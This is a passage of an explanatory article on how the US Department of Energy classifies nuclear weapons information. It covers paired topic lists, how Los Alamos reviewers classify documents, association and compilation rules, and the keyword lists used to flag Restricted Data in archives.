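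- **Something other than a weapon.** The context made him doubt this. A 2014 magazine article later strengthened the doubt, because its caption described a very similar image as an "intentionally simplified" model of a nuclear weapon body.
- **An approved unclassified shape.** Sandia might have used a harmless stand-in, like the multipurpose test object. He thought this the most plausible answer, but it puzzled him that anyone would choose a stand-in that looked so much like a weapon.

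Pavel Podvig, replying to the article, suggested a variant of the first explanation, in which one reviewer made a mistake and everyone afterwards assumed that the logo was unclassified. Wellerstein answered that Sandia would surely have changed the logo in that case. Sandia was using a somewhat different version by 2019, but Wellerstein attributed the difference to careless graphic design. Podvig's suggestion still weakens the argument from repetition, because if later reviewers relied on the first approval, half a dozen presentations are little better evidence than one.

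Some evidence suggests that Sandia took the review of logos seriously. Smith (2012), in *Review and Approval for B61-12 Graphics for Center 2000 Logo Design*, submitted pictures of a nuclear bomb for use in another logo. This shows that logo artwork could go through review, but it isn't direct evidence about the SIERRA graphic, which was already in use five years earlier.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the released guide because DOE deleted the topics that might apply. Insiders can offer little help because DOE's "no comment" policy bars them from confirming or denying published secrets. If they commented freely on harmless pictures and refused only on sensitive ones, each refusal would reveal that a picture was sensitive. Cheryl Rofer, who has worked on declassification, told Wellerstein that his guess was as good as hers.

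Wellerstein did not ask Sandia about the graphic, because he expected the lab to confirm at most that it was unclassified. That would not explain why reviewers had approved it. They might have judged that the picture resembled no real weapon, or that whatever it showed was harmless.

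## A published list that pairs unclassified facts with classified details

DOE deleted the topics from TCG-NAS-2, but an unclassified US government list shows what topics on nuclear weapons can look like. Its numbered topics cover subjects such as testing, weapon effects and production. Most topics have an entry "a", marked "Unclassified", and an entry "b", marked "Classified". In the topic on use control, for example, entry "a" is the fact that many US weapons have special features to prevent unauthorised use, including permissive action links (coded locks) and disablement systems. Entry "b" is all other information about those features.

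The "b" entries name kinds of information without giving any of it, so the list can be unclassified. Manley saw that defining a secret may reveal it, a problem the list mostly avoids because it is much less accurate than a guide. According to the National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995), DOE's headquarters and field offices had some 880 detailed classification guides at the time, which a short list can only summarise.

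The list also leaves out classification levels and categories. "Classified" could mean anything from Confidential to Top Secret, so a reviewer could not mark a document from the list alone. The classified items fall into different categories. Weapon yields are FRD, for example, but some information on hardening (the protection of weapons against nuclear explosions) is presumably NSI, because CG-HR-3 has a chapter on it.

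### Who issued the list

The list survives in a web-crawl archive, but the copy gives no title, date or issuer. DOE is the most likely issuer, because the list refers readers to DOE's catalogue of nuclear tests and to a handbook on weapon effects that DOE published with the Department of Defense.

The paired list may be a draft that DOE released on 27 June 1994. The National Research Council cites a DOE document of that date called "Draft Public Guidelines to Department of Energy Classification of Information". The Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Hears Calls for Openness Loud and Clear* describes a draft that Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary's department released at a press conference that day. The draft identified the types of information DOE classifies, and DOE asked the public which items should be secret. The paired list fits this description well, but neither source quotes the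 draft, so the match is unproven.

The contents of the list point to about the same time:

- The number, names, dates and locations of all US nuclear tests are unclassified. A 1992 study for DOE was still recommending that release, and DOE had made it by the time of the National Research Council's review.
- Past trends in the size and total yield of the stockpile are unclassified, but with "no numerical values". DOE released some of those numbers at the June 1994 press conference.
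- The status of research on pure fusion weapons is classified. DOE released the main facts about it in 1998.

The text was therefore probably written between 1992 and mid-1994. If it is the June 1994 draft, it unsurprisingly had not been updated to include the stockpile figures released the same day.

DOE may never have finished the guidelines. The National Academies' *Summary of Recommendations*, a chapter of the National Research Council's review, urged DOE to release a final version promptly. The Department of Energy's *Openness Policy*, a later web page of policy documents, does not include a final version. The list records policy in the early 1990s, and DOE has since changed at least some of the boundaries between classified and unclassified information.

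### What separates the two entries

The table sorts some of the topics by what makes the difference between an unclassified and a classified item.

| Difference | Unclassified | Classified |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or method | Many US weapons have use control features | All other information about those features |
| General description or numbers | Past trends in the size of the stockpile, in words | Stockpile totals |
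| Range or exact figure | The yield range of a specified weapon | The yield itself (implied, with no "b" entry) |
| Weapons in general or a specified weapon | How many unspecified weapons the government has dismantled, or how fast | The same figures for specified weapons |
| General technique or weapon application | Standard engineering and scientific methods, as used in nuclear testing | Test methods that reveal classified design information |
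| Name or description | The names of computer codes used for weapon design | Any other description of those codes |

Several of these differences are between three levels of detail. The first is the bare fact, as in a "fact of" statement. The second is a general description of roughly how something works or how large it is. The third is a parameter, which is a specific value such as a yield in kilotons.

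The line between unclassified and classified information falls at different points on this scale for different subjects, so an author cannot infer it for one subject from another. For use control, it comes right after the fact, so even a general description is classified. For the yield of a specified weapon, it comes after the general description, so the range is unclassified but more specific details are not. For US tests in the Pacific through 1961, everything on the scale is unclassified, including the total yield of each test.

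The default also varies by subject. Information about the design and operation of nuclear explosive devices is classified unless it is general information that DOE has declassified. Information about weapon effects, such as blast and heat, is unclassified by default, since little of it is sensitive in itself. Most of the unclassified information is in *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the 1977 handbook by Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan. Effects data become classified if they reveal something about the weapon that produced them or have strategic or tactical importance.

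Use control is a natural subject for an early line between unclassified facts and classified details. According to the Department of Energy's 2010 order on sensitive use control data, such information could significantly help an adversary set off a weapon without authorisation or stop its authorised use. The order limits access to people with a verified need for the information. A general description of a lock could help a thief, but the fact that many weapons have locks probably reveals little.

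DOE's lawyers may have given it another reason to release bare facts. The National Academies' *Issues in Classification Policy*, another chapter of the 1995 review, describes how they traditionally interpreted the Atomic Energy Act. Under that interpretation, once DOE had declassified an area of RD, it could not classify new information in that area unless the original decision included a caveat allowing it. If DOE had simply declassified use control, it might have been unable to classify a feature that engineers invented later. Releasing one fact and classifying "all other information" avoids this risk. The 1995 committee advised DOE to reconsider the interpretation, since a different one might let it protect new discoveries without a change in the law.

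The distinction between weapons in general and a specified weapon has little to do with detail. The total number of weapons dismantled in a year is as exact as the number for one type, but only the number for one type is classified. The total is unclassified as long as it does not reveal classified information about the stockpile. Some facts about a specified weapon are also unclassified, such as its yield range.

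For a few topics, classification depends on whether a statement describes a possibility or an actual case. An author may write that a site can store nuclear weapons, as long as the statement does not reveal that weapons are there. The locations, capacities and inventories of actual storage sites are classified. The unclassified and classified statements can be equally detailed and can concern the same site.

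Unclassified information may still be subject to other controls, as in TCG-NAS-2. In 1981 Congress allowed DOE to restrict some unclassified information as Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI). According to the National Academies, UCNI can include weapon information that DOE has already declassified, if spreading it would significantly raise the risk of illegal weapons production, theft or sabotage. DOE may share UCNI only with certain groups of US citizens who need it.

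### Yield ranges and exact yields

The list gives three yield ranges for specified stockpile weapons: below 1 kiloton, from 1 to 1,000 kilotons, and above 1,000 kilotons. The middle range reveals little about a weapon because it would include both the Hiroshima bomb, at about 15 kilotons, and a weapon sixty times as powerful.

The list does not cover narrower yield ranges, such as "tens of kilotons" for a named weapon, which would be much more informative. Its wording suggests that only the three ranges given are unclassified. DOE's current regulation has a narrower example, "less than 20 kilotons", but that is for nuclear tests, and an author could not safely apply it to a weapon in the stockpile.

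An early classification subcommittee under the physicist Alvin Graves saw no security value in protecting the approximate yields of tests within the continental United States. It wanted to keep officials from classifying other information merely because a reader could use it to work out a rough yield, though it did not want them to announce the yields themselves.

The list classifies the yield of every test unless the government has specifically declassified it. The declassified yields include those of the Pacific tests through 1961, many other atmospheric tests and some underground ones. The list's reason for protecting the rest is that an official figure would confirm or correct other countries' estimates. Those countries can estimate the size of an explosion from seismic waves recorded far away, but their estimates may be imprecise.

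In 1995 the National Academies argued for releasing the yields of nuclear tests since 1962. They thought a potential proliferator was very unlikely to learn anything about weapon design from the figures. Scientists could also use them to calibrate networks of seismic detectors, by comparing the signal from an explosion with its known yield. This could lead to wider international cooperation in detecting tests.

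In both arguments, an official yield makes seismic estimates more accurate, but the two differ over who benefits. The Academies' case is convincing for a country trying to build its first bomb, because the yield of an American test would not tell it how to make one. The case is weaker for an established nuclear power that wants to assess American weapons, a possibility the passage on yields does not cover.

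By early 1995, DOE had declassified the list of all past tests but had not reached agreement with the Department of Defense on yields after 1962. According to a table reproduced by the National Research Council, DOE needed the Defense Department's concurrence to release a test's name together with its yield, or to connect the name with a "Mark" or "W" number, the official designators of weapons. It could release the connection between a test and the device's nickname without concurrence. Each decision was about releasing a connection, even if the test's name was already public.

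### Why detail alone does not decide hardening

The three topics on hardening show most clearly that classification does not simply rise with detail. Their wording is slightly shortened here. "Designated" appears to mean the same as "specified", and an electromagnetic pulse is a burst of energy that can damage electronics.

| Topic | Unclassified | Classified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A programme exists to harden unspecified nuclear weapons or weapon systems against x-rays and neutrons | How vulnerable or hardened weapons are, and the means employed to harden them, whether or not the weapon is specified |
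| 2 | Generalised statements on how hardening may be accomplished in undesignated weapons | Identifying a designated weapon as hardened to a particular effect |
| 3 | Designated or undesignated weapons have an unspecified degree of hardening against neutrons, gamma rays, x-rays, electromagnetic pulse, heat or blast | Materials and techniques applied to a specified weapon, if they reveal how hardened or vulnerable it is |

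For an imaginary Weapon A, the sentence "Weapon A has some hardening against nuclear effects" is unclassified. The sentence "Weapon A has hardening against blast" is classified, although it is no longer and contains no numbers or techniques. Several pages on how engineers might harden weapons in general could still be unclassified, so the amount of detail alone does not determine whether a text is classified.

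The list gives no reason for this, but a plausible one is that the sentence about blast distinguishes Weapon A from other weapons. If every weapon has some hardening, an adversary learns nothing new from being told that Weapon A does, but knowing that designers hardened it against one particular effect might suggest that it is weaker against others.

That would matter to someone planning a defence against incoming warheads. The section on weapon effects lists as unclassified the fact that some defence systems use x-rays, neutrons or blast to destroy their targets, but lists their ability to destroy incoming warheads as classified. A defender choosing among these effects would want to know which one a particular warhead could withstand. General pages on hardening would not include this information, however technical they were.

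The three topics are also hard to apply together. Topic 3 lists six effects joined by "or". If an author could pick just one, then "Weapon A has an unspecified degree of hardening against blast" would be unclassified under topic 3. But that sentence also identifies a designated weapon as hardened to a particular effect, so topic 2 would classify it. The topics are consistent only if an author must refer to the effects as a group or to hardening in general.

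Topics 1 and 2 also seem to conflict. Topic 1 classifies the means employed to harden even unspecified weapons, while topic 2 allows general statements on how hardening "may be accomplished". The difference is probably between possible and actual methods. If so, an author could write that engineers might use a certain technique, but not that they have used it in American weapons. An editor who changed "could use" to "use" to make a sentence more direct might turn an unclassified sentence into a classified one.

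Topic 3 classifies the techniques applied to a specified weapon only if they reveal how hardened or vulnerable it is, a condition that topic 1 lacks. Topic 3 may be an exception for techniques that reveal nothing about the level of protection, or it may just repeat part of topic 1. A note in a full guide could clarify which.

### Computer codes and secrets of context

In some topics, every part of a classified statement is public, and only the connection between the parts is secret. The topics on computer codes (programs) are the best examples.

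Suppose a university publishes a program for simulating fluids, with its source code and manual. Anyone may read, run and discuss it. But the list classifies the fact that an unclassified code is "used or useful" for nuclear weapon design. A statement that weapon designers use the program would therefore be classified, even though it reveals nothing new about how the program works.

The rule for codes that weapon designers write themselves is nearly the reverse. Their names are unclassified, but all other descriptions are classified. Authors may write in general terms about the kinds of physics in some design codes, as long as they do not specify which codes.

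Together, these rules let the public know either what a code does or that it is used in weapon design, but not both. The name of a secret code reveals little, because readers cannot look up what the code does. If a code is public, readers can study every line of it, so learning that designers use it could show them which methods the designers rely on.

The list does not resolve every case. "The names of codes used for weapon design" are unclassified, and these presumably include the name of any public code that weapon designers use. But giving that name as an example would reveal the classified fact that the code is used for weapon design. The rule on names probably applies only to codes whose contents are not public.

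"Useful" is also broader than "used". A public code might be useful for weapon design even if no designer had ever run it, and many outside physicists could reasonably guess whether it was. A separate, narrower topic covers codes that simulate the movement of radiation or particles. It classifies such codes when they are "authoritatively identified" as used or useful for weapon design. The word "authoritatively" suggests the concern is confirmation by someone who knows, rather than speculation by outsiders.

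The Department of Energy's (DOE's) "no comment" policy follows the same reasoning. The bulletin on it, listed in DOE's *Statutes, Regulations, and Directives for Classification Program*, also covers people who collect publications containing classified information, or lists of such publications. A list of public codes that an insider considered useful for weapons would be similarly sensitive, because the selection would reveal the insider's knowledge.

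Running a public code can also produce classified results, depending on the user's data. The list classifies codes or results that reveal classified material properties or design information, whatever the code's original purpose. Programmers can avoid this by using an invented object, such as the multipurpose test object in TCG-NAS-2.

Outside computing, the list also classifies the association of certain programmes with the Nevada Test Site, although the site itself was well known and much of the preparation for tests there was impractical to hide. Similarly, under US guidance on classifying hardware, an unmodified electronic part that anyone can buy never becomes classified, but its use in a particular system may reveal something secret about that system. DOE has a formal rule for such associations.

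A reviewer cannot find this kind of secret by inspecting the item itself. A reviewer would find nothing classified in the source code of the university's program, and the program would remain unclassified even after an insider wrote that weapon designers used it. The classified information would be in the insider's sentence, which might contain no technical terms.

### Words that need judgement

A reader of the list often has to interpret ordinary words. One topic allows authors to state several declassified ideas about weapons "without elaboration" but, like the 1979 release about the hydrogen bomb, gives no test for what counts as elaboration. The catch-all phrase in the use control topic, "all other information", is also hard to interpret, though it looks stricter. Calling a permissive action link a coded lock goes slightly beyond the fact in the "a" entry, so on a literal reading the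 words "coded lock" would be classified, which can hardly be the intention.

"Reveal" causes more trouble because it appears in some form in at least eleven entries. Whether a fact reveals something depends on what the reader already knows. For example, the rate at which a factory makes a component is unclassified unless it reveals classified information about the stockpile. Most people would learn nothing about the stockpile from an output of 200 components a year, but someone who knew that each weapon needed two could work out that the factory made enough for 100 weapons a year. The list does not specify whether reviewers should imagine an ordinary reader or an expert who has collected everything else in print.

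Other terms require technical knowledge to apply. Manufacturing techniques are generally unclassified, but those of "unique significance" to making nuclear explosive devices are classified. To judge this, a reviewer has to know what else a technique is used for. If another industry adopted the technique, it could lose its unique significance even if the list stayed the same.

Some entries are circular for an outsider. Test methods are classified if they reveal "classified weapon design information", so a reader has to know which design information is classified before applying the rule. The list defines design information as anything that is necessary for building a device or "contributes to an understanding of its functioning". The second half of this definition is so broad that it would cover a university physics textbook, even though basic physics is unclassified.

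A reviewer with access to the detailed guides can usually resolve this circularity by looking up the design information. An outsider without that access might reasonably treat anything near the boundary as classified, or go no further than the exact wording of the "a" entries.

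## How a Los Alamos reviewer decides whether a report is classified

Trained reviewers, called derivative classifiers, interpret guide topics for staff at DOE's laboratories. Sinkula's 2018 handbook describes how this works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where almost all derivative classifiers are senior scientists or engineers who know the subjects they review.

The handbook puts into practice the Department of Energy's order *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), or DOE O 475.2B. The order applies to DOE offices and to contractors whose work may generate classified information. DOE's catalogue entry, Nelson-Burns's *DOE O 475.2B, Identifying Classified Information* (2014), lists the order as current. The handbook is ten months older than the revised regulation, which sets the deadlines for questions sent to DOE headquarters.

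### Who must submit a document

Anyone at Los Alamos who writes a document in a potentially classified subject area must take it to a reviewer, including students, managers and subcontractors' staff. UCOR's *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed*, a notice from another DOE contractor, defines a classified subject area as any area with written classification guidance. A report on such a subject needs a review even if it contains nothing classified.

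The author therefore only has to judge whether a guide exists for the subject. Only reviewers may hold the guides, so authors rely on a yearly briefing and on extracts from some guides. The extracts give the reasons for classification and the broad guidance, but not the topics.

Emails count as documents too. Staff may send purely administrative messages without a review, and they may send technical information if a reviewer has already checked it. But a colleague's reply can add a comment that, together with the original message, reveals something classified.

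Until the review, the author must mark the document as a working paper and protect it at the highest level and category it might contain. The document must go to a reviewer within 180 days, or sooner if it leaves the group writing it or goes into permanent files.

Ordinary reviewers at Los Alamos cannot approve a document in a classified subject area for public release. The laboratory's Classification Office makes that decision, including for web pages and testimony to Congress. The only exception is for subjects that the laboratory has designated in advance as unclassified.

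To become a reviewer, an employee needs a manager's nomination, a Q clearance (the higher of DOE's two clearances) and expertise in the subject, and must pass a test on classification. The laboratory's Classification Officer then appoints the employee in writing for named subject areas. Los Alamos requires a refresher every year and a new test every two years. DOE's order requires retraining every two years but lets the appointing official decide whether to test again. Reviewers who miss the retraining lose their authority until they complete it, and lose the appointment if they take more than 90 days to do so.

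### From the subject to a guide topic

The handbook sets out the reviewer's decision in prose and in a flow chart. In outline, the steps are:

1. Check that the subject is within the reviewer's expertise and written authority. If it isn't, pass the document to another reviewer or to the Classification Office.
2. Check whether another agency or a foreign country might classify any of the information. If so, find a joint guide or the other agency's guide.
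3. Compare the contents with DOE's guides. If the document contains classified information, choose a level and category for the whole document, its title and any abstract.
4. If the guides do not settle the question, refer it to the Classification Office.
5. If nothing is classified, check for UCNI and Official Use Only information. A reviewer needs separate authority to make a decision about UCNI.

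If the document passes all these checks, the reviewer tells the author that it is unclassified, and it needs no marking.

Reviewers may use only the guides for their own subject areas, and must read each guide's introduction. They must use the latest version and may not keep old ones, even for reference. If no current guide covers some information, DOE's order does allow reviewers to use an unclassified topic in a cancelled guide to show that the information is not classified. A Los Alamos reviewer would need the Classification Officer's help, because nobody else at the laboratory may hold cancelled guides.

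The order is also stricter than the Department of Energy's regulation about classifying a document on the basis of an older one. Under the order, a DOE reviewer needs a classification officer's permission to classify a document as RD or FRD this way. Over-marked paragraphs should therefore affect new reports less often at Los Alamos.

The reviewer classifies a document if it contains information that is "in substance" the same as information a guide describes as classified, even if the wording differs. If a guide classifies a weapon's yield, an author cannot avoid classification by writing "sixty thousand tons of TNT" instead of "60 kilotons".

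The test for clearing information without a guide topic is stricter. According to Sinkula, a reviewer may treat information as unclassified if it has no technical or programmatic content, or if it is identical to information the government has officially released. Rewording a secret therefore does not make it unclassified. If an official release has been reworded, the reviewer may have to find a topic that covers the new version.

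While reading, the reviewer should consider how people use the information or item, what they could infer from it and its context, and whether it forms a classified association with other unclassified information. These questions help somewhat with topics that depend on whether a statement "reveals" something, but they do not specify how much to assume the report's reader already knows.

The reviewer classifies the whole document by combining the highest level with the highest category found anywhere in it. RD ranks above FRD, which ranks above NSI. A report that contains Secret NSI and Confidential RD therefore becomes Secret RD, although none of the information in it is Secret RD. DOE's lower clearance, the L clearance, covers only some combinations of level and category, so someone who holds it might be allowed to read each part separately but not the whole report.

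### A memo about an invented warhead

Suppose a Los Alamos engineer writes a four-sentence memo about a warhead called the Thimble. The warhead is invented, as are the computer codes BRAMBLE and Teacup. The paired list stands in for a classification guide here, although a real reviewer could not use it. The list gives no classification levels, so the levels in the table are assumptions.

| Sentence in the memo | Rule in the paired list | Decision |
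|---|---|---|
| "The Thimble's yield is between 1 and 1,000 kilotons." | This range is unclassified for a specified weapon | Unclassified |
| "Its exact yield is 60 kilotons." | The exact yield is classified | Secret FRD |
| "One of our weapon design codes is called BRAMBLE." | The names of design codes are unclassified | Unclassified |
| "Teacup, a public program for simulating fluids, is useful for weapon design." | The fact that an unclassified code is useful for weapon design is classified | Confidential RD |

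The first sentence is unclassified because it uses one of the list's three ranges. If the engineer had written "between 50 and 70 kilotons", the reviewer would need a more detailed topic to decide whether that range was too narrow.

The exact yield is FRD, like other weapon yields. The sentence about Teacup concerns weapon design, so its category is presumably RD.

The sentence about BRAMBLE is unclassified only because it gives so little detail. "We used BRAMBLE to calculate the Thimble's yield" would also describe what the code does, which the list classifies. The engineer might add that just to explain where the yield figure came from.

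The highest level in the memo is Secret and the highest category is RD, so the whole memo is Secret RD. The front lists the reviewer's name and position and the guide's title and date, but no declassification date. The memo's title should be unclassified, since it will appear in mail logs and databases.

The reviewer does not have to mark each sentence, because DOE requires such marks only on documents without RD or FRD. Without them, a later reader cannot tell from the markings that two of the memo's sentences are unclassified. A later reviewer also could not use the memo as a source for classifying another document.

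The engineer can most easily make an unclassified version while drafting, by deleting the sentences about the exact yield and Teacup, putting "Unclassified Version" in the title, and asking a reviewer to confirm that nothing classified remains. Once the classified memo is final, removing the same sentences takes two reviews, one of them by a derivative declassifier. At Los Alamos, only analysts in the Classification Office hold that position. The electronic file also stays classified until approved software has cleaned it, because most word processors keep information about deleted text.

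When a document should reach as many people as possible, the regulation also recommends that the author put the classified information in a separate addendum and leave the main text unclassified.

### When guides are silent or disagree

Suppose the engineer adds a fifth sentence, about a new way of making a component, and no guide has a topic that covers it. The sentence may still be classified, but the reviewer has no authority to give it a level and category. Reviewers in 1946 could use their own judgement here, but Los Alamos reviewers now have to refer such cases to someone else.

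The reviewer first contacts the laboratory's Classification Office. If the office cannot solve the problem, the problem goes to the federal classification officer at DOE's field office. Possible new RD must go on to DOE headquarters. Some guides include topics for this situation that require reviewers to protect new developments at the highest level and category and refer them to headquarters.

The Department of Energy (DOE) regulation gives the Director of the Office of Classification 30 days to determine whether current guidance classifies the information. If it does not, the Director must make an initial determination and report it within 90 days of receiving the document. The document stays at least Secret in the meantime, so a harmless report can be kept secret for three months if the guides don't cover its subject. The delay should be shorter for later reports on the same subject, because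 DOE adds initial determinations to its guides where appropriate.

When two topics with different classification levels describe the same information equally well, the reviewer uses the more restrictive one until someone clarifies the guidance. But if one guide is out of date, the reviewer should follow the most recent guide, even if the older one is stricter.

These rules favour secrecy in doubtful cases, but DOE also treats excessive secrecy as an error. Under the handbook, marking a document Secret RD when it should be Confidential RD is misclassification. Reviewers must also consider whether other agencies need the information, since a marking that is too high can prevent them from receiving it.

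A final marking that is too high is harder to correct than one that is too low. A Los Alamos reviewer can raise the level of a laboratory document but cannot lower it. The regulation would allow a reviewer to lower the level when a guide supports the change, but at Los Alamos only a derivative declassifier may do so.

### Association and compilation

The reviewer must also read the whole document, because sentences that are unclassified separately may be classified together. Suppose the engineer removes the sentence about Teacup and writes on page 1, "The program in Appendix A is useful for weapon design." Appendix A gives only the name Teacup. Page 1 does not name the program and the appendix does not mention weapons, but a reader who sees both learns the same classified fact as before.

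This is classification by association. It also covers facts that are already classified, if combining them reveals something with a higher level or a more restrictive category. If the reviewer marks individual parts of the document, each part of the association gets the association's level and category. The sentence on page 1 and the name in the appendix would both become Confidential RD. A related rule, the Keystone Principle, forbids splitting classified information into parts that are each unclassified.

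Classification by compilation applies to a large number of often similar items. Even if every item is unclassified, their selection, arrangement or completeness can add enough value to make the document classified. For example, if an analyst collected thousands of published facts about deliveries to a weapons factory, the complete set might show how the factory's work had changed over time, even though no single delivery would reveal much.

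| | Association | Compilation |
|---|---|---|
| What is classified | A statement that follows from two or more particular facts | A document with a large number of often similar items |
| Who decides if a guide topic applies | The reviewer | The reviewer |
| Who decides if no topic applies | The reviewer must refer the question | The Director for RD and TFNI, the Director or a Department of Defense official for FRD, an original classifier for NSI |
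| Marks on individual parts | Allowed, and each part gets the level and category of the association | Never allowed |

The reviewer has less freedom over compilations because they are harder to define. A topic can specify which facts people must not connect in an association, but for compilations neither DOE's order nor its regulation specifies how many items make a "large number", or how many an author would have to remove before the rest became unclassified. If no topic exists, someone has to judge whether the collection adds enough value to need protection.

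A compilation must carry a notice that reviewers may not use it as a source for later decisions. The Department of Energy's order doesn't explain why, but the reason is probably that the classification applies to the collection as a whole, not to each item in it. A reviewer who took one delivery date from the factory document and copied the document's marking would be classifying a published fact.

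DOE forbids marking the individual items in a compilation as unclassified. This may be because readers could then copy the items one by one, as the markings would allow, until they had rebuilt the whole collection.

### Information that is already public

If a magazine had published the Thimble's exact yield and the engineer cited the article in the memo, the reviewer would still classify the sentence. A report on a classified subject needs the same review as any other report, even if the author found everything in public sources such as the internet.

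The reviewer may, however, clear information that is identical to what the government has officially released. It is not always obvious what counts as an official release. According to Sinkula, records of congressional hearings do not necessarily count, although anyone can read them.

Under DOE's "no comment" policy, the reviewer can explain to the engineer, who has a clearance, why the sentence is classified, but neither of them may tell the magazine or any other uncleared person whether the published number is right or whether it is classified.

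The policy also covers published documents with old classification markings. A report stamped "Secret" that appears on a public website may no longer be secret, because the agency may have declassified it without anyone changing that copy. Only an appropriate official of the agency that wrote the report can determine its current status. Staff with a clearance must therefore avoid commenting on marked documents as well as unmarked ones.

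Reviewers also apply the policy to some private messages. If another organisation sends an unmarked email that contains classified information, a Los Alamos reviewer advises the recipient to take it to the Classification Office, which contacts the other organisation. The reviewer should not resolve the matter with the sender.

Under the regulation, DOE may also refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists when a member of the public requests it under FOIA, but only if the document's existence or nonexistence is itself classified.

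### Challenges, errors and disagreement

An employee who thinks a reviewer has made a mistake can start by talking to the reviewer, who may consult another reviewer or an expert on the subject. If the employee and reviewer still disagree, the employee can appeal to the laboratory's Classification Office. The challenge becomes formal when the employee puts it in writing and asks for a written response.

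An employee who is not satisfied with the office's response can send the challenge through DOE's field office and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, to the Director of the Office of Classification. Employees may also write directly to the Director at any time. DOE forbids managers to punish anyone for making a challenge.

The Director normally has 60 days to respond. For NSI, the Director may take longer after notifying the employee, who can take the challenge to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel if the Director has not responded within 120 days.

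Employees who accept that a topic classifies certain information, but think the information no longer needs protection, can submit a declassification proposal instead. Members of the public can also submit one. They have to describe the information in writing, which may be difficult for someone who has never seen the classified version.

Sinkula acknowledges that reviewers may assign different levels or categories when a guide's topics are broadly worded, and that a higher authority then has to decide. The Classification Office can overrule a reviewer, but it does not penalise an incorrect decision if the reviewer had the right authority and interpreted the guide reasonably. Reviewers can face penalties if they are careless or act outside their authority.

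The Department of Energy's order also requires a yearly check of classification decisions in each programme, field office and contractor with a classification officer. The official in charge uses standard statistical methods to choose a sample of classified documents, and adds a similar number of unclassified documents on classified subjects. The unclassified documents can reveal secrets that reviewers missed altogether, which a sample of classified documents could not. The official then counts each type of error, including documents classified too high or too low.

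These checks measure how often decisions differ from the checking official's judgement, not how often reviewers working independently would disagree with each other. To measure that, several reviewers would have to classify the same documents without seeing each other's decisions, and DOE would have to record their answers before anyone settled the differences.

When DOE prepares a classified document for release, two people review it. The first brackets the classified passages, and the second confirms or changes the brackets. On paper copies, they must use an erasable pencil so that they can easily resolve their differences. The procedure isn't designed to measure disagreement, and once they erase a bracket, the page no longer shows that they disagreed about it.

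## Word lists for finding nuclear secrets in government archives

Los Alamos reviewers have guides and know the subjects they review, but reviewers at other agencies often have neither the guides nor the knowledge. Suppose a State Department reviewer opens a box of cables from the 1950s to decide whether the public may see them. Most of the secrets in the box are probably NSI, but one cable might mention where the Army stored nuclear weapons. That location would be FRD, which is exempt from automatic declassification.

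Reviewers cannot rely on markings to find classified nuclear information. Many documents that contain it, especially historical ones, have no RD or FRD marking, according to the Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, a booklet revised in April 1996. DOE wrote the booklet to help reviewers notice these documents, and also offered a 90-minute briefing. The current edition, *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), has about 25 pages of words to look for.

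### Flagging a document and deciding about it

The 2026 booklet has a prominent warning: "This book will not help you determine what is and what isn't classified." It helps with an earlier step, which is deciding whether someone at DOE should look at the document. Reviewers should refer any classified document to DOE if at least one of these is true:

- DOE, one of its predecessors or one of its subordinate organisations produced it.
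- It has an RD or FRD marking, whoever produced it.
- It has no such marking but contains RD or FRD terms in context.

A trained DOE reviewer then uses a guide to decide whether the document contains anything classified. If there is no RD or FRD in it, DOE tells the agency it is free to release the document. The agency's reviewer does not have to work out whether the information might be RD or FRD.

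The third test is the hardest because most of the listed words also have innocent uses. DOE's example is "barrier". A reviewer should refer a document if the word appears in a passage on uranium production or gaseous diffusion (a method of enriching uranium), but not because it appears in a passage on physical security. A reviewer who is unsure of the context should refer the document. A few terms, such as "implosion-assembled weapon", have no innocent use and require a referral wherever they appear.

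The list gives a context for each term, usually "Nuclear Weapon Design/Utilization", but no definition beyond spelling out abbreviations. This is enough to tell a reviewer who has never heard of COLEX that it relates to lithium production. It is less helpful for ordinary words on the list, such as "event", "device", "retirement", "popcorn", "squash" and "zipper". A reviewer can safely ignore "popcorn" in a memo about a canteen, but may not recognize a suspicious use of the word.

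Two further lists cover organisations and people. The list of people includes Richard Tolman, Henry Smyth and John Manley, who were all involved in the first releases of nuclear information. A name alone is only a reason to read more carefully, but the reviewer should refer the document if it also discusses one of the technologies or programmes in the booklet.

The Department of Energy does not penalise unnecessary referrals, and would rather receive many of them than have one RD or FRD document released by mistake. It attributes many errors to reviewers who saw a listed word in the right context but wrongly decided that it wasn't sensitive, and a longer list would not prevent these errors.

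DOE's training therefore teaches reviewers enough about nuclear technology to recognise the context of a word, but also tries to convince them not to judge whether the information is sensitive. These two judgements may be hard to separate in practice, because a reviewer who decides that a word is out of context has also decided that DOE need not see the document.

### What changed between editions

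The advice has changed little in two decades. The 2005 and 2018 editions of the Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* have the same warning, the same three grounds for referral and the same example of the barrier. In both, "a hundred" unnecessary referrals, probably a figure of speech, are preferable to one mistaken release. The 2026 edition has "many" instead.

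| Subject | 2005 and 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign nuclear programmes | Be careful, and refer the document if in any doubt | Refer it if listed terms appear in the context of nuclear weapon design, production or use |
| TFNI | Not named as a category | Named, but reviewers should not try to tell it from RD |
| Types of US nuclear weapon | Four, including boosted weapons | Three, without boosted weapons as a separate type |
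| Examples of delivery systems and warheads | Jupiter missile and 8-inch howitzer; W33 and B61 warheads | Air Launched Cruise Missile and 8-inch howitzer; W33 and W80 warheads |

The change for foreign programmes matters most, because referral now depends less on whether the reviewer has doubts. The change in weapon types probably has no effect on referrals, since "boosted weapon" still requires one automatically. DOE has also made small edits to the word list itself since 2005, such as adding "control rod" and removing "extended life".

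### The Kyl-Lott amendment

The law also requires referral. In October 1998 Congress passed a provision, usually called the Kyl-Lott amendment, to prevent the accidental release of RD and FRD during automatic declassification. It requires agencies to review records page by page before declassifying them. A law passed the following year extended this requirement to records that agencies had already declassified.

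In December 2025 Congress moved the provision to a new place in the U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data*. If a review finds restricted data or formerly restricted data in a record, nobody may declassify the record until the Secretary of Energy and the head of the agency that holds it determine that it is suitable for declassification. The Department of Energy and the National Archives must also have a plan that covers reviewer training and how much agencies will use automated tools.

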